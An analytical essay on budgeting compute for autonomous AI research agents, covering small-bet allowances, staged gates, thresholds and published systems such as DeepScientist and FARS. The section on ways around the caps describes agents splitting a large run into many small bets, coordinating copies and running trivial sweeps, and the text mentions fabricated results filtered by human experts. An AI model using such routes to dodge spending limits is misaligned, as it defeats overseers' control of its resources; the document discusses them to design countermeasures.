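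Experiments that missed their registered threshold were often still informative. A later panel of three AI reviewers found the evidence informative in half of the sound experiments that missed, mostly because it counted against the hypothesis, and inconclusive in a fifth of the sound experiments that passed. In one case, four sessions tested the same idea, and the panel read all four results as support. Three had set the threshold at 5 percentage points and passed, while the fourth had set it at 8 and missed. The laboratory should therefore keep the result of a small bet that misses its threshold, because it may have settled the question.

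All of these labels come from AI models. Two of the three auditors were also among the six models under study, and the auditors knew each experiment's result when they judged its value. When Kanke planted errors in ten experiments, the auditors caught eight and raised no false alarms on the originals, but they often disagreed about whether an experiment had followed its registration. The agents also knew that all five experiments would run, so they had less reason to rank them carefully. No person ranked the same proposals, and an experienced researcher might have chosen better.

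A $50 review of a $3 bet could not pay for itself even if nearly all the bets were worthless, so the argument against reviewing them doesn't depend on the count of 194. The count does matter in deciding whether to run the bets at all. At rTaste's average for single agents, each sound, valuable and new result cost about $8. If human judges accepted only a tenth as many, each would cost about $80.

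### What the allowance contains

A small-bet allowance needs five parts. The amounts below are examples for a laboratory whose reviews cost $50.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Cap per bet | $100, for accelerator time and tokens together |
| Cap per agent and week | $300, shared with any copies or helpers the agent starts |
| Registered prediction | "At least 5% fewer steps than the baseline on the tiny model: 30%" |
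| Log | Code version, prediction, cost and result of every run, including failed ones |
| Forbidden actions | Contacting outside systems, using other people's credentials, changing the limits, the log or the scoring code, releasing anything to users |

The cap per bet follows from the rule. If refusing a good idea did no harm, the imaginary expert, who refuses 35% of bets, would save an average of 35% of a bet's cost per review. Review has to save $50 to break even, so it would be worthwhile only for bets above $143. If a good idea is worth $2,000, the break-even point rises to about $430. A cap of $100 is therefore cautious and still leaves ample room for the ten-minute optimizer run.

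The weekly cap limits the total loss, so the laboratory should set it at an amount it could afford to lose. With 200 agents at $300 each, it could lose $60,000 a week. An agent and its copies have to share one cap, since otherwise the agent could raise its budget by starting more copies.

The software that launches the runs should enforce both caps. Kanke's setup gave the model implementing each experiment at most 60 model calls, $6 for those calls and 90 minutes in total. When the model neared any limit, every tool except the one for submitting results stopped working. But the setup checked spending and time only between model calls, so a single long step could exceed those limits. On a shared cluster, the scheduler should end the job itself.

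The prediction takes one line and names a measurement, a threshold and a probability. Unlike a justification, it doesn't need anyone to accept it. An agent may run a bet that it gives a 5% chance of success, and a failure shouldn't count against the agent. The laboratory should judge the agent by whether about one in twenty of its 5% bets succeed, which the laboratory can check from the log once the agent has made a few hundred predictions.

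The forbidden actions stay forbidden at any budget because an experiment's price is a poor guide to the harm it can do. A $3 run could send ten thousand emails or publish a private dataset. Kanke banned hosted AI services, human annotation and web browsing from every experiment, however small. A laboratory should also keep a list of subjects, such as dangerous pathogens, that always need approval.

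### Ways around the caps

Agents can defeat the purpose of an allowance without breaking its rules, and some would do so by accident. The remedies below are untested design proposals.

An agent that wants a $5,000 training run can split it into fifty bets. Each bet spends $100 on training, saves the model and stops, and the next continues from the saved model. The weekly cap would spread this over 17 weeks, but 17 cooperating agents could finish in one. The remedy is a shared cap for related bets. The launcher records which earlier files each run loads, identifying them by their contents because an agent can rename a file. Runs that build on each other, or that test the same registered claim, then count toward one cap of, say, $300.

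Honest research can look exactly like splitting a large project into small bets to avoid review, since an agent that improves an idea in ten small steps also reuses its own files. An agent that reaches the shared $300 cap should therefore face a gate, where it shows what the money has produced and asks for more.

Agents are likely to place near-duplicate bets even if none of them intends to. For one of the papers in rTaste, the four larger models began all eight of their sessions by writing the same experiment, a check of the paper's correctness argument. Eight copies of a $3 experiment waste little money, but a thousand agents with the same idea would spend $3,000 on one answer.

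To prevent this, the launcher can search the log before each run and show the agent any close match with its result. It should let the agent decide whether to go ahead, because software can't reliably tell when two experiments are the same. When two AI judges in rTaste compared the 415 experiments with published work, one found 28 that closely resembled it and the other found 117. A deliberate repeat can also be a useful check on the earlier result, if the agent labels it as a repeat.

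Large numbers of trivial variants are harder to stop. An agent could test 500 learning rates that differ by a fraction of a percent, at 60 cents each, and predict "no measurable difference: 99%" every time. Each run would be cheap and technically new, and the agent's forecasting record would be nearly perfect, but it would use up its week's allowance and learn almost nothing.

One remedy is to count a sweep over many settings as a single bet, with one budget and one prediction. The log records the number of variants so that a checker can later correct for the number of tries.

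The laboratory can also have a fresh model predict each result from the registration alone. In rTaste, such a model predicted about as well as the agent did. If the model predicts a result with near certainty, the run will probably yield little new information. The laboratory shouldn't forbid these runs, because a valuable long shot also looks almost certain to fail, but it could limit them to a fifth of each agent's allowance. That leaves room for long shots and stops an agent from spending its whole week on trivial runs.

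### What justification does better

Making an agent justify its experiment exposes confusion, catches duplicates and lets people see where research is heading. The rule leaves out these benefits, but an allowance with a log and registered predictions keeps some of them.

A searchable log of past runs can replace most of the duplicate check. Reviewers catch duplicates by remembering earlier work, and their memories have gaps. When Baig and colleagues recorded researchers discussing their disagreements, 9% of the disagreements came from one of them not knowing about relevant prior work. The log covers everything the laboratory's own agents have run, including failures that nobody would have published. It doesn't cover outside work, so the agent still needs to search the literature.

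The log also shows where research is heading, though only after the runs have started. For $3 bets the delay hardly matters. A bigger problem is that the log doesn't include the purpose of each run. Three hundred optimizer experiments could be the start of a serious project or an agent repeating itself without making progress. The registration form in rTaste had a field where the agent named the larger study that the experiment would justify if it passed. Adding that field to the log would take one more line, and a research lead could then read a weekly summary grouped by intended study.

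Confusion is the hardest problem to catch without a proposal. A registered prediction requires the agent to specify what it will measure, but the measurement may have little to do with the question. In rTaste, experiments by GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model, were sound as often as those by GPT-6.1 Sol. They ran as registered but produced informative evidence about half as often.

A written case gives someone a chance to notice this. In the study by Si and colleagues, one idea was so vague that the researcher assigned to it had to invent the method, and the researcher dropped the project. An AI reader can catch the worst cases at almost no cost. When Ho and colleagues altered 100 sound proposals so that the experiment no longer matched the hypothesis, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. For small bets, the launcher could pass the AI reader's warnings to the agent and let it decide whether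 to fix the experiment or run it anyway.

A person has to catch subtler confusion, and can do so by reading a random sample of bets after they have run. The researchers in TASTE spent about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion. At that pace, one person could read 20 logged bets and their results each week in a little over three hours. If an agent's experiments keep failing to answer the questions they were designed to answer, the laboratory can cut the agent's allowance or make it write proposals again.

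## Research systems that already promote ideas in stages

Even when agents can start small experiments freely, a laboratory still has to decide which experiments should get more compute. Several automated research systems already make this decision, and the paper on one of them, DeepScientist, reports enough numbers to follow the system's ideas from proposal to success.

### DeepScientist, from 5,000 ideas to 21

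In *DeepScientist*, Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) describe a system that worked for about a month at a time on 16 GPUs. They gave it three published methods to improve: one for finding which agent caused a team of AI agents to fail, one for speeding up a language model's output, and one for detecting AI-written text.

DeepScientist starts by looking for weaknesses in the existing method and proposing ideas to fix them. A language model reads the system's record of earlier findings and gives each new idea three scores from 0 to 100, for utility (vᵤ), quality (v_q) and exploration value (vₑ), which is how much the system might learn by trying something uncertain. DeepScientist then implements the idea with the highest value of

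wᵤvᵤ + w_q v_q + κvₑ.

The weights wᵤ and w_q set how much promise counts, and κ sets how much uncertainty counts. Weng and colleagues set all three to 1, so the rule picks the idea with the highest total. Suppose one idea scores 80 and 75 for promise and 20 for uncertainty, for a total of 175, and a stranger idea scores 55, 60 and 70, for a total of 185. DeepScientist would test the second. If κ were 0.5, the totals would be 165 and 150, and it would test the first.

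Statisticians call this an upper-confidence-bound rule. Its last term is usually a bonus calculated from data, which is large for an option with few trials and shrinks as results arrive. Here a language model assigns the term instead, so the rule loses its usual mathematical guarantees. The rule also ranks ideas against each other, so the best idea in a poor batch still gets tested.

In the second stage, a coding agent builds the idea into a copy of the existing method's code and runs the experiment. DeepScientist then reruns the main script itself, because about half of the agent's first attempts had not finished. If the idea beats the baseline, it moves to a third stage, where other agents remove one component at a time to see what each contributes (ablations), test the idea on new datasets and write a paper.

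| Stage | Ideas entering | Ideas passing | Pass rate | Stated cost per idea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propose and score | About 5,000 | About 1,100 | 22% | $5 |
| Implement and test | About 1,100 | 21 | 1.9% | $20 in model calls, plus GPU time |
| Analyse and write up | 21 | No further gate | | $150 |

About one idea in 240 succeeded, meaning that its result beat the baseline. The project used over 20,000 GPU-hours, or about 950 per success, and cost about $100,000, or $4,800 per success. The improvements varied a lot in size. The best new method for identifying which agent caused a failure raised accuracy on one test from 16.7% to 47.5%, while the best speed improvement was 1.9%. A gate that only checks for an improvement would treat these two results the same.

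Weng and colleagues' GPU figures don't quite agree. They estimate that a test takes about one GPU-hour, which would make 1,100 for all the tests. They also estimate that testing all 5,000 ideas would have taken over 100,000 GPU-hours, or at least 20 each. The project's total works out to about 18 GPU-hours per test, much closer to the second figure. GPUs may have sat idle while the models planned and wrote code, but the paper doesn't explain the gap. A laboratory that budgets from these figures should use the larger one.

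Proposing 5,000 ideas at $5 each cost $25,000, slightly more than the $22,000 in model calls for coding all the tests.

### Why the tests failed, and what more GPUs bought

Experts examined 300 of the failed tests. About 60% had ended early because of errors in the code. Most of the rest ran properly and showed no improvement or a worse result.

If the sample is typical, about 650 of the 1,079 failures were broken experiments that didn't test the idea. Only about 450 ideas were tested, and 21 of those succeeded, which is a rate of nearly 5% rather than 1.9%. If the untested ideas were good at the same rate, fixing the code would have produced about 30 more successes. The true number is probably lower, since an idea that is hard to code may also be a confused one. Still, the gate should send ideas whose runs crashed back to be rerun with better code, and stop ideas whose runs finished below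 the baseline.

In a separate one-week experiment, Weng and colleagues varied the number of GPUs. Each GPU was used to work on a different weakness of the existing method, and findings were shared across all of them. The smallest allocations produced no successes, 4 GPUs produced one, and 16 GPUs produced eleven. Weng and colleagues call this a near-linear return, although going from 4 to 16 GPUs quadrupled the compute and multiplied the successes by eleven.

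With counts this small, it is still plausible that successes rise in proportion to the number of GPUs. If 16 GPUs produce 11 successes in a typical week, 4 GPUs should produce 2.75 on average, and they would produce one or none about a quarter of the time by chance. Shared findings could also have made each GPU more productive, as Weng and colleagues suspect. One week on 16 GPUs is about 2,700 GPU-hours, or 244 per success, a quarter of the figure for the whole project. Perhaps the first improvements to a method are easier to find than later ones.

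DeepScientist also had more human help than its description as "fully autonomous" suggests. Three human experts supervised it, inspected all the experimental results and filtered out fabricated ones. The itemised costs leave out their time, which would add about $27,500 if they spent ten minutes on each of 1,100 results at $150 an hour.

### What opens the gate in other systems

DeepScientist's first gate depends on an opinion about an untested idea. *ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) uses a small experiment instead. The system, from Google Cloud AI Research, first reproduces the existing method on part of a benchmark, then runs the new idea on the same part. A critic agent compares the results and rates the idea. An idea rated "Bad" is dropped, one rated "Good" moves to the full benchmark, and one rated "Engineer" goes back for tuning or code changes. The system also drops any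 idea that hasn't earned a "Good" after a fixed number of repairs.

The "Engineer" verdict partly solves DeepScientist's problem with broken code by giving a promising idea several attempts. More attempts also give a weak idea more chances to pass by luck. The full benchmark is a second check on this, because the idea has to beat the originally published result there.

ScientistTwo improved on 86 of 107 published papers, by 25.2% on average. This 80% success rate isn't directly comparable with DeepScientist's 1.9%, because it counts problems rather than ideas, and ScientistTwo can try many ideas on each problem. Counted by problem, DeepScientist succeeded on three out of three. A laboratory should therefore report how many ideas it tried for each success as well as how many problems it solved.

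In *FARS* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a system from the company Analemma, the gate comes later, after the main experiments. A planning agent divides each project into ordered tasks: set up the software, run the baselines, run the main experiments, evaluate whether the method works, and only then run experiments that analyse why. If the evaluation finds that the evidence doesn't support the hypothesis, FARS skips the analysis but can still write up the negative result.

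FARS also has a gate before any experiment, where an automated reviewer accepts, revises or rejects each proposal. After repeated failures, though, the system goes ahead with its best draft. This prevents endless revision, but a proposal can fail review several times and still get compute. A stricter design would let the system give up on the topic.

Over 417 hours, FARS produced 166 papers for about $186,000, or $1,120 each. Volunteer reviewers gave them an average score of 3.2 on a ten-point scale, where 6 means acceptance. About 93% of reviews criticised the experiments, most often for covering too few datasets or situations. This is partly because FARS deliberately writes short papers. But Tang and colleagues also found that some papers lacked enough evidence for even one narrow claim, and a gate that saves compute on those projects achieves little.

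*Experimental Experience Modeling for Autonomous Research* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps a library of its past experiments, each with a short lesson about when the result applies. Before a full-scale experiment, a language model searches the library and judges whether the lessons are enough to decide what to do with the idea. If they are, the system pursues, revises or rejects the idea without running anything. Otherwise, it identifies the missing information and runs a pilot of at most two minutes to get it.

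Suppose an agent wants to try the new optimizer on a larger model, and the library records that a similar optimizer became unstable at that size. The system could train for two minutes to check for the instability instead of running a smaller copy of the whole experiment. This works only when someone can name the one thing that would settle the decision. The library starts empty for each research question, so this approach saves compute only late in a project.

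AI Scientist-v2, which Yamada and colleagues presented in 2025, uses longer stages. A manager agent takes each project from a working prototype to tuning, then to the main experiments, and finally to ablations. Within each stage, the system writes several versions of an experiment and builds on the most promising, a method Nam and colleagues describe as a best-first tree search. The next stage starts from the best version.

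AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that improves computer programs by trial and error, has the simplest gates. Its users can supply tests of increasing difficulty, and a candidate program reaches the harder tests only if it does well on the easier ones. DeepMind calls this an evaluation cascade. It suits problems where a program can score every answer, so no language model has to judge whether a result is promising.

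| System | Cheap step | What opens the gate | What the idea gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScientist | Scores from a language model | Highest total score | Implementation and a test |
| DeepScientist, second gate | One test | A result above the baseline | Further analysis and a paper |
| ScientistTwo | Part of a benchmark | A consistent gain over the reproduced baseline | The full benchmark |
| FARS | Main experiments | Evidence that the method works | Analysis experiments |
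| Experimental Experience Modeling | Past results, then a two-minute pilot if necessary | A model's judgment that the idea deserves more | A full-scale experiment |
| AI Scientist-v2 | A working prototype | Completion of the stage, with the best version going on | Tuning, main experiments, ablations |
| AlphaEvolve | Easy tests | Good scores on those tests | Harder tests |

Like AIM, most of these systems check their own results, so their success counts are only as reliable as those checks. Passing a gate also gives an agent more compute without changing what it is allowed to do. DeepScientist's coding agent, for example, has full permissions inside its sandbox from its first test.

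### A second budget for the best run

All these designs assume that an idea that does well on a small budget will do something useful with a larger one. Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *ResearchGym*, tested a simple version of this assumption. They took five prominent machine-learning papers from 2025, removed each paper's new method from its code, and asked an agent to beat the older methods that remained. The agent ran on GPT-5, a 2025 model, and attempted each task three times, with up to 12 hours and $10 of model calls per attempt.

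Garikaparthi and colleagues then resumed the best run on each task with another 12 hours and $10. The extra budget didn't improve the results on any task. Most runs had stopped improving, and the agent spent the extra time on retries. In the original runs, scores had typically levelled off after about nine hours.

The promotion rule was part of the problem because it picked the best of three runs even when all three were bad. Only one of the 15 runs had beaten its baseline. On the reinforcement learning task, the best run scored 1,407 against a baseline of 3,395. If promotion had required a score above the baseline, as DeepScientist's second gate does, only one of the five promoted runs would have received more money.

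Spending the same $10 on a fresh run might have worked better. On one task, the three runs averaged 31% accuracy but the best reached 80%, so luck early in a run seems to matter a lot. If four runs are independent and equally likely to be the best, the fourth has a one-in-four chance of beating the first three. Over five tasks, the chance of at least one new best would be 76%. Five resumed runs are too few to prove that continuing is worse, but a gate should at least allow a restart instead of a bigger budget.

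More money also can't give the agent a skill it lacks. In a few other runs, Garikaparthi and colleagues told the agent the main idea of the paper's winning method. The agent often understood the idea but still failed to match the baseline, because it couldn't build or test the method well enough. In another run, it started three training jobs at the same time, saw empty log files and cancelled all three after 52 minutes without finding out whether anything was wrong.

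Claude Code with Opus 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2, which had 24 hours and $20 from the start, were similarly unreliable, though Codex did better overall. Newer models may make better use of a second budget. Whatever the model, an agent requesting a second budget could list the experiments it would run, and a plan only to "try again" would be a poor justification if the run had been stuck for three hours.

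### Where the GPU-hours went in a ten-week project

Most of an agent's runs are short, but together they may use very little of its compute. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026), one agent worked for about ten weeks on redesigning an image-recognition model. It submitted some 150 jobs, which used about 2,400 GPU-hours. Of the roughly 130 jobs that ran for at least five minutes, half took less than about two and a half hours, and the longest took about six days.

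If the 65 shorter runs had each used one GPU for the full two and a half hours, together they would have used about 160 GPU-hours, or 7% of the total. A single six-day run on eight GPUs would have used 1,152, almost half. These figures are only illustrations, because the study doesn't break the total down by run, but Safdar and Saadeldin confirm that the longest runs were mostly multi-day validation runs on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. When compute use follows this pattern, the gate before full validation controls most of it.

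In the final phase, the agent tested each idea with 100 passes through the training data, while full validation took 300. Only two of the 18 ideas helped. The best design raised accuracy from 77.65% to 77.91%, and full validation would have taken about another week on H100 GPUs. The human team decided not to run it because the result wouldn't have changed the study's conclusions. The agent's rule was to keep any change that improved on the current best design, and it didn't cover whether the next run was worth the GPU time.

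Some results from the small runs also didn't hold in larger ones. On a small dataset, the agent found that accuracy rose by 0.68 percentage points when it turned off mixup, a technique that blends pairs of training images. On a harder dataset, with a model almost four times larger, turning mixup on raised accuracy by 0.77 points. Two other training settings reversed in the same way. The dataset and the model changed together, so it isn't clear which caused the reversals. The agent had carried over the old settings and started to recheck them only after a person told it to.

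People also widened the agent's options during the project, but they did so because it was stuck. After 42 ideas, they gave it access to research papers and encouraged it to change the model's code rather than just its settings. The share of ideas that changed code rose from 5% to 76%, while the share that succeeded rose only from 36% to 38%. Even so, Safdar and Saadeldin think the project would have stalled without the change. An agent that has run out of useful ideas within its current limits may need wider options rather than a larger compute budget.

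### Would the same compute do better without gates?

None of the results above compares a staged system with the same system using the same compute without gates. ScientistTwo's 86 improved papers, for example, could be due more to its underlying model than to testing on part of a benchmark first.

Some gates clearly save money. Analysing each of DeepScientist's 1,079 failures at $150 apiece would have added about $162,000 to a $100,000 project. But most of those failures had nothing to analyse, so any sensible researcher would have stopped there too. It is harder to tell whether the earlier gates pick the right ideas to test.

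The closest evidence is an ablation in which Weng and colleagues removed DeepScientist's selection rule and tested 100 randomly chosen ideas for each of the three tasks. The success rate was "effectively zero", compared with about 1 to 3% for the ideas the rule had selected.

If the selection rule were useless, 300 random ideas should have produced about six successes, and the chance of none would be about 0.3%, so the rule probably helped. But it can't have raised the success rate by more than a factor of 4.5, because it passed 22% of the ideas. Even if it had caught every good idea, random ideas would succeed 22% as often as selected ones, or 0.4% of the time. That is about one success in 300 tests, so finding none would be unsurprising.

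The comparison also leaves out the cost of proposing and scoring ideas. DeepScientist did this for about 4.5 ideas for every one it tested, and an ungated system could have spent some of that money on more tests. The selected ideas may also have had an advantage because later ones could build on earlier successes. The ablation covers only the choice of which ideas to test, whereas a staged scheme also has to set how much more compute each idea that passes should get.

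When Wei and colleagues removed only the two-minute pilots from their system, its average score on 25 research topics fell from 0.674 to 0.565, below the best rival system's 0.596. A language model assigned the scores, with half the weight on whether the conclusions followed from the results. The weaker version still had a gate, but its gate used only past results, so the comparison shows more about the value of fresh evidence at a gate than about the value of the gate itself. The two versions may also have used different amounts of compute, since Wei and colleagues give token counts for the full system but no compute figures for the version without pilots.

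Staged budgets have been used for longer in a narrower task, tuning the settings of a known program. Methods such as successive halving start with a list of settings and a fixed measure of success, then repeatedly drop the worse candidates and give the rest more compute. But open-ended research ideas may each need different evidence, as Wei and colleagues point out.

A fair experiment would give two copies of the same system the same total compute, including the compute used for scoring and checking. One copy would use gates, and the other would test ideas in random order, giving each idea the full budget, until the compute ran out. The laboratory would then compare verified successes. This experiment takes a lot of compute when successes are rare. To reliably detect an increase in the success rate from 1% to 2%, each copy would need to complete roughly 2,300 tests. At DeepScientist's 18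 GPU-hours per test, the two copies together would use about 83,000 GPU-hours, four times what the original project used. On easier problems, where gates might raise the rate from 10% to 20%, about 200 tests per copy would be enough.

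## Setting the stages, budgets and thresholds

Until someone runs that comparison, the best way to judge whether a gate is worth having is to do the arithmetic. The result depends mostly on how many resources the later stages use compared with the test, and on how often the test is wrong.

### What a gate is worth

Suppose a bet has a 5% chance of paying 100 and otherwise pays nothing. It costs 1 to start and another 10 to finish. A laboratory that commits all 11 at the outset gets back 5 on average, for an average loss of 6.

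Now suppose the starting cost buys a test that shows for certain whether the bet is good. The laboratory pays 1 every time, but it pays the other 10 only in the one case in twenty where it will collect 100. Its average gain is

0.05 × (100 − 10) − 1 = 3.5.

The bet itself is no better than before. The whole improvement of 9.5 comes from not finishing the bad ones.

Real tests make mistakes. If the gate passes 80% of good bets and 10% of bad ones, the average gain is

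0.05 × 0.8 × 90 − 0.95 × 0.1 × 10 − 1 = 1.65.

The false stops lose 0.9 on average and the false passes lose 0.95. The gate could be much less accurate and still be useful. If it still passed 10% of bad bets, it would break even if it passed only 43% of the good ones.

Roberts and Weitzman (1981), in *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects*, worked out a general rule for this kind of decision. In their model, a project costs money at every step and brings a benefit only on completion, and its funder can stop at any time. In oil exploration, which they mention as an example, a company may expect a field to lose money and still be right to pay for a cheap seismic test, because it will build a rig only if the result is encouraging.

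Write C for the expected cost of finishing the project, μ for the benefit the funder currently expects, and σ for the standard deviation of that benefit, which measures how uncertain it is. The funder should continue as long as

C ≤ σ × φ(μ/σ) ÷ (1 − Φ(μ/σ)),

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a point and Φ is the share of its area to the left of that point.

If finishing costs 10 and the benefit is certain, the benefit has to be at least 10 to justify continuing. If the benefit's standard deviation is also 10, an expected benefit of about 3 is enough. At a standard deviation of about 12.5, the funder should continue even with an expected benefit of zero, because it can stop when the news turns bad and will never have to accept a bad final result.

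The formula assumes that uncertainty follows a bell curve and shrinks steadily as money is spent. Roberts and Weitzman point out that sudden breakthroughs don't fit this assumption, and a 5% chance of 100 is closer to a breakthrough. A laboratory therefore shouldn't calculate its thresholds from the formula, but it can still use two of its lessons: a more uncertain bet should have a lower threshold, and the threshold should be especially low at the start if the early stages remove a lot of uncertainty for little money.

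Weitzman, Newey and Rabin, in *Sequential R&D strategy for synfuels*, applied the rule to US subsidies for making liquid fuel from coal. They thought the government only had to decide whether the fuel looked promising enough to investigate further, not whether to launch a crash programme. Under their main assumptions, a $10 billion development programme was worth continuing even if the government expected the fuel to cost up to $11 a barrel more than imported oil. If the government had needed to commit to the whole programme at once, it would have been worthwhile only if the fuel was expected to cost about $2.50 a barrel less than oil.

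### A funnel of 1,000 bets

A larger example shows where the compute goes. Research agents start 1,000 bets at 10 GPU-hours each, and 2% of the bets are good. Gate one passes 80% of the good bets and 10% of the bad ones, and each bet that passes gets 200 GPU-hours. Gate two passes 85% of the remaining good bets and 5% of the remaining bad ones, and each bet that passes gets a full test of 2,000 GPU-hours. The fractions in the table are averages over many such rounds.

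| Stage | Good bets | Bad bets | GPU-hours per bet | Total GPU-hours | Good ideas lost at the next gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 980 | 10 | 10,000 | 4 |
| 2 | 16 | 98 | 200 | 22,800 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 13.6 | 4.9 | 2,000 | 37,000 | |

The total is 69,800 GPU-hours, or about $209,000 at $3 per GPU-hour, excluding tokens and independent checks. About 18.5 bets reach the last stage, and 73.5% of them are good, so each good idea found takes about 5,130 GPU-hours. With the same compute and no gates, the laboratory could fully test 35 randomly chosen bets and would find 0.7 good ideas on average.

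*When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) describes drug development in the same terms. Each gate multiplies the ratio of good candidates to bad ones by the share of good candidates it passes divided by the share of bad ones it passes. In the funnel, the ratio starts at 1 to 49. Gate one multiplies it by 8 and gate two by 17, which brings it to almost 2.8 to 1.

This calculation assumes that passing gate one by luck doesn't make a bad idea more likely to pass gate two. If both tests use the same small dataset, an idea that happens to suit that dataset can pass both. Scannell and Bosley found that adding a second test can even lower the share of good candidates among those promoted, when the second test largely repeats the first and poorly predicts the final outcome.

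A laboratory can decide whether to keep a gate by working out what would happen without it. If the funnel had no gate two, all 114 bets that passed gate one would go straight to full tests. The laboratory would find 16 good ideas instead of 13.6 but use 238,000 GPU-hours. Gate two therefore saves about 70,000 GPU-hours for each good idea it loses, so the laboratory should keep it unless a good idea is worth more than that.

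Each additional gate usually helps less than the one before. Weitzman and colleagues suspected that three or four stopping points are practically as good as an unlimited number, and they found that even one came reasonably close. Every gate takes time and requires someone to check a result, so a laboratory without strong reasons for more could start with two or three.

Compute already used shouldn't affect the decision at a gate. At the start of the funnel, the laboratory expects to use 5,130 GPU-hours per good idea. After stage 1, it expects to use about 4,400 more per good idea, and after stage 2, about 2,700 more. If a good idea is worth 4,800 GPU-hours, the laboratory shouldn't start the funnel, but if it has already finished stage 1, it should continue.

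### Moving the thresholds

A gate's threshold is the score a bet needs to pass. Lowering it lets through more good bets and more bad ones. The table estimates what happens when the laboratory moves one threshold far enough to double or halve the share of bad bets that pass. It assumes that the scores of good bets and bad bets follow bell curves with the same spread but different averages.

| Change | Good bets passed | Bad bets passed | Total GPU-hours | Good ideas found | GPU-hours per good idea |
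|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80%, then 85% | 10%, then 5% | 69,800 | 13.6 | 5,130 |
| Gate one looser | 90% | 20% | 103,000 | 15.3 | 6,730 |
| Gate one stricter | 68% | 5% | 50,500 | 11.6 | 4,370 |
| Gate two looser | 92% | 10% | 81,800 | 14.7 | 5,560 |
| Gate two stricter | 76% | 2.5% | 62,000 | 12.2 | 5,100 |

A laboratory should compare the GPU-hours needed to find one more good idea with the GPU-hours that idea is worth. It should not minimise the figure in the last column, which is lowest for strict gates. Loosening gate one finds 1.7 more good ideas for 33,200 GPU-hours, or about 19,500 each. Loosening gate two finds 1.1 more at about 10,750 each. If a good idea is worth 15,000 GPU-hours, the laboratory should loosen only gate two.

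The best threshold also changes as research progresses. Once agents have found the easy improvements, fewer of their new bets will be good. If the share of good bets fell from 2% to 1%, the same gates would find 6.8 good ideas at about 8,070 GPU-hours each, and only 58% of the bets reaching the last stage would be good. The gates would seem less accurate even though they hadn't changed.

All of this depends on knowing how often a gate is right. Scannell and Bosley suggest that drug researchers assemble standard collections of known compounds to calibrate their tests. An AI laboratory could do the same by running stage 1 on 20 improvements it has already adopted and 80 changes known to be useless, using 1,000 GPU-hours. If 16 of the 20 improvements passed, the estimated pass rate for real improvements would be 80%, though the true rate could plausibly be between 56% and 94%. The estimate would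 probably also be too high, because the laboratory found those improvements using similar tests.

### Promoting the best half

Another approach, which requires no threshold, is to rank the bets and promote the best ones. Successive halving, the tuning method mentioned earlier, works this way. As described in *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization* (Jamieson and Talwalkar, 2015), it divides the budget equally among the rounds. In each round, it splits that round's share equally among the remaining candidates, then drops the worse half.

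With 64 bets, a budget of 3,840 GPU-hours is split into six rounds of 640. Each bet gets 10 GPU-hours in the first round. The best 32 then get another 20 each, the best 16 another 40, and so on until the last two get another 320 each. The winner has used 630 GPU-hours by the end, while an equal split would have given every bet 60.

Jamieson and Talwalkar tested successive halving on a program that predicts film ratings, with 64 combinations of settings. Splitting the budget equally among the combinations took two to eight times as long as successive halving to reach the same error. They also proved a limit on how much worse successive halving can do than an equal split.

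Successive halving also needs few measurements, which matters if someone has to verify each one. Ranking 64 bets over six rounds takes 126 scores, while a rule that drops one bet at a time takes about 2,080. In another of Jamieson and Talwalkar's experiments, the two rules needed about the same amount of training, but successive halving finished more than ten times faster because scoring took so long.

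The main risk of successive halving is stopping a good candidate too early. Jamieson and Talwalkar note that nobody can rule out a candidate for certain without knowing how quickly it will improve, and an idea that starts slowly may be dropped before it catches up. Hyperband, a later method, tries to reduce this risk.

Ranking is a relative gate, because whether a bet passes depends on the other bets, while a milestone is an absolute gate that passes any bet reaching the stated result. Suppose 20 bets arrive at gate two and none is good. Promoting the best half sends ten bad bets to full tests, at 20,000 GPU-hours. The absolute gate, which passes 5% of bad bets, sends one on average. If 15 of the 20 are good, the relative gate promotes ten and rejects at least five good bets, while the absolute gate promotes about 13.

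A relative gate makes spending predictable. It also works when nobody yet knows what a good score is, which is common in a new line of research. But it has to score every bet on the same scale, and a faster optimizer is hard to rank against a better way of filtering training data. Near-duplicates are also a problem, because if four agents submit the same mediocre idea, it can take four places and push out something better.

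A laboratory can require every project to reach its milestone. If there isn't enough compute for all the projects that pass, it can rank them and put the lowest-ranked on hold.

### How much to release to one agent

The funnel's budgets of 10, 200 and 2,000 GPU-hours are invented. One way to base a limit on evidence is to use METR's expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and people achieve equal improvements. Agents are more cost-effective than people below that budget and less so above it.

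On the NanoGPT speedrun, the horizon was about $3,300 for Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5. In most runs, experiments made up 70 to 90% of the cost. METR thinks its setup encouraged waste by giving each agent continuous access to 32 GPUs, but it doubts that a cheaper setup would change the horizons much.

The estimate of human cost is much less certain. METR's figure of $2,500 for a 1% speedup assumes about 16 hours of work, an estimate based largely on interviews with two leading contributors. If the true cost were $1,000, Opus 4.8's horizon would fall to $120, and if it were $10,000, the horizon would rise to $14,400, above the $10,000 cap on each run. Some of the agents' improvements were also too fragile to use. The speedrun's maintainer would have accepted changes worth roughly 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and half of GPT-5.5's.

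Even a precise horizon would be too high as a spending limit, because it compares total costs. Suppose an agent achieves a 1% speedup with its first $1,000, another 0.3% with its next $1,000 and almost nothing after that, reaching 1.32% at $3,300. People would also achieve 1.32% for $3,300, so that is the horizon. But the agent's second $1,000 bought an improvement that people could have made for $750. The laboratory should have stopped the agent at about $1,000, when it had achieved a speedup that would have cost $2,500 with people. METR calls the $1,500 difference the cost saving.

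The limit should cover everything agents spend on a problem, including failed attempts. METR argues that agents can find only certain kinds of improvement, which explains why running an agent twice doesn't double the gain. A second copy mostly finds what the first one found, so it shouldn't get a new budget. When the agents reach the limit, a person could take over or work with them. METR measured only agents working alone, but it expects that people and agents could often do better together than either could alone.

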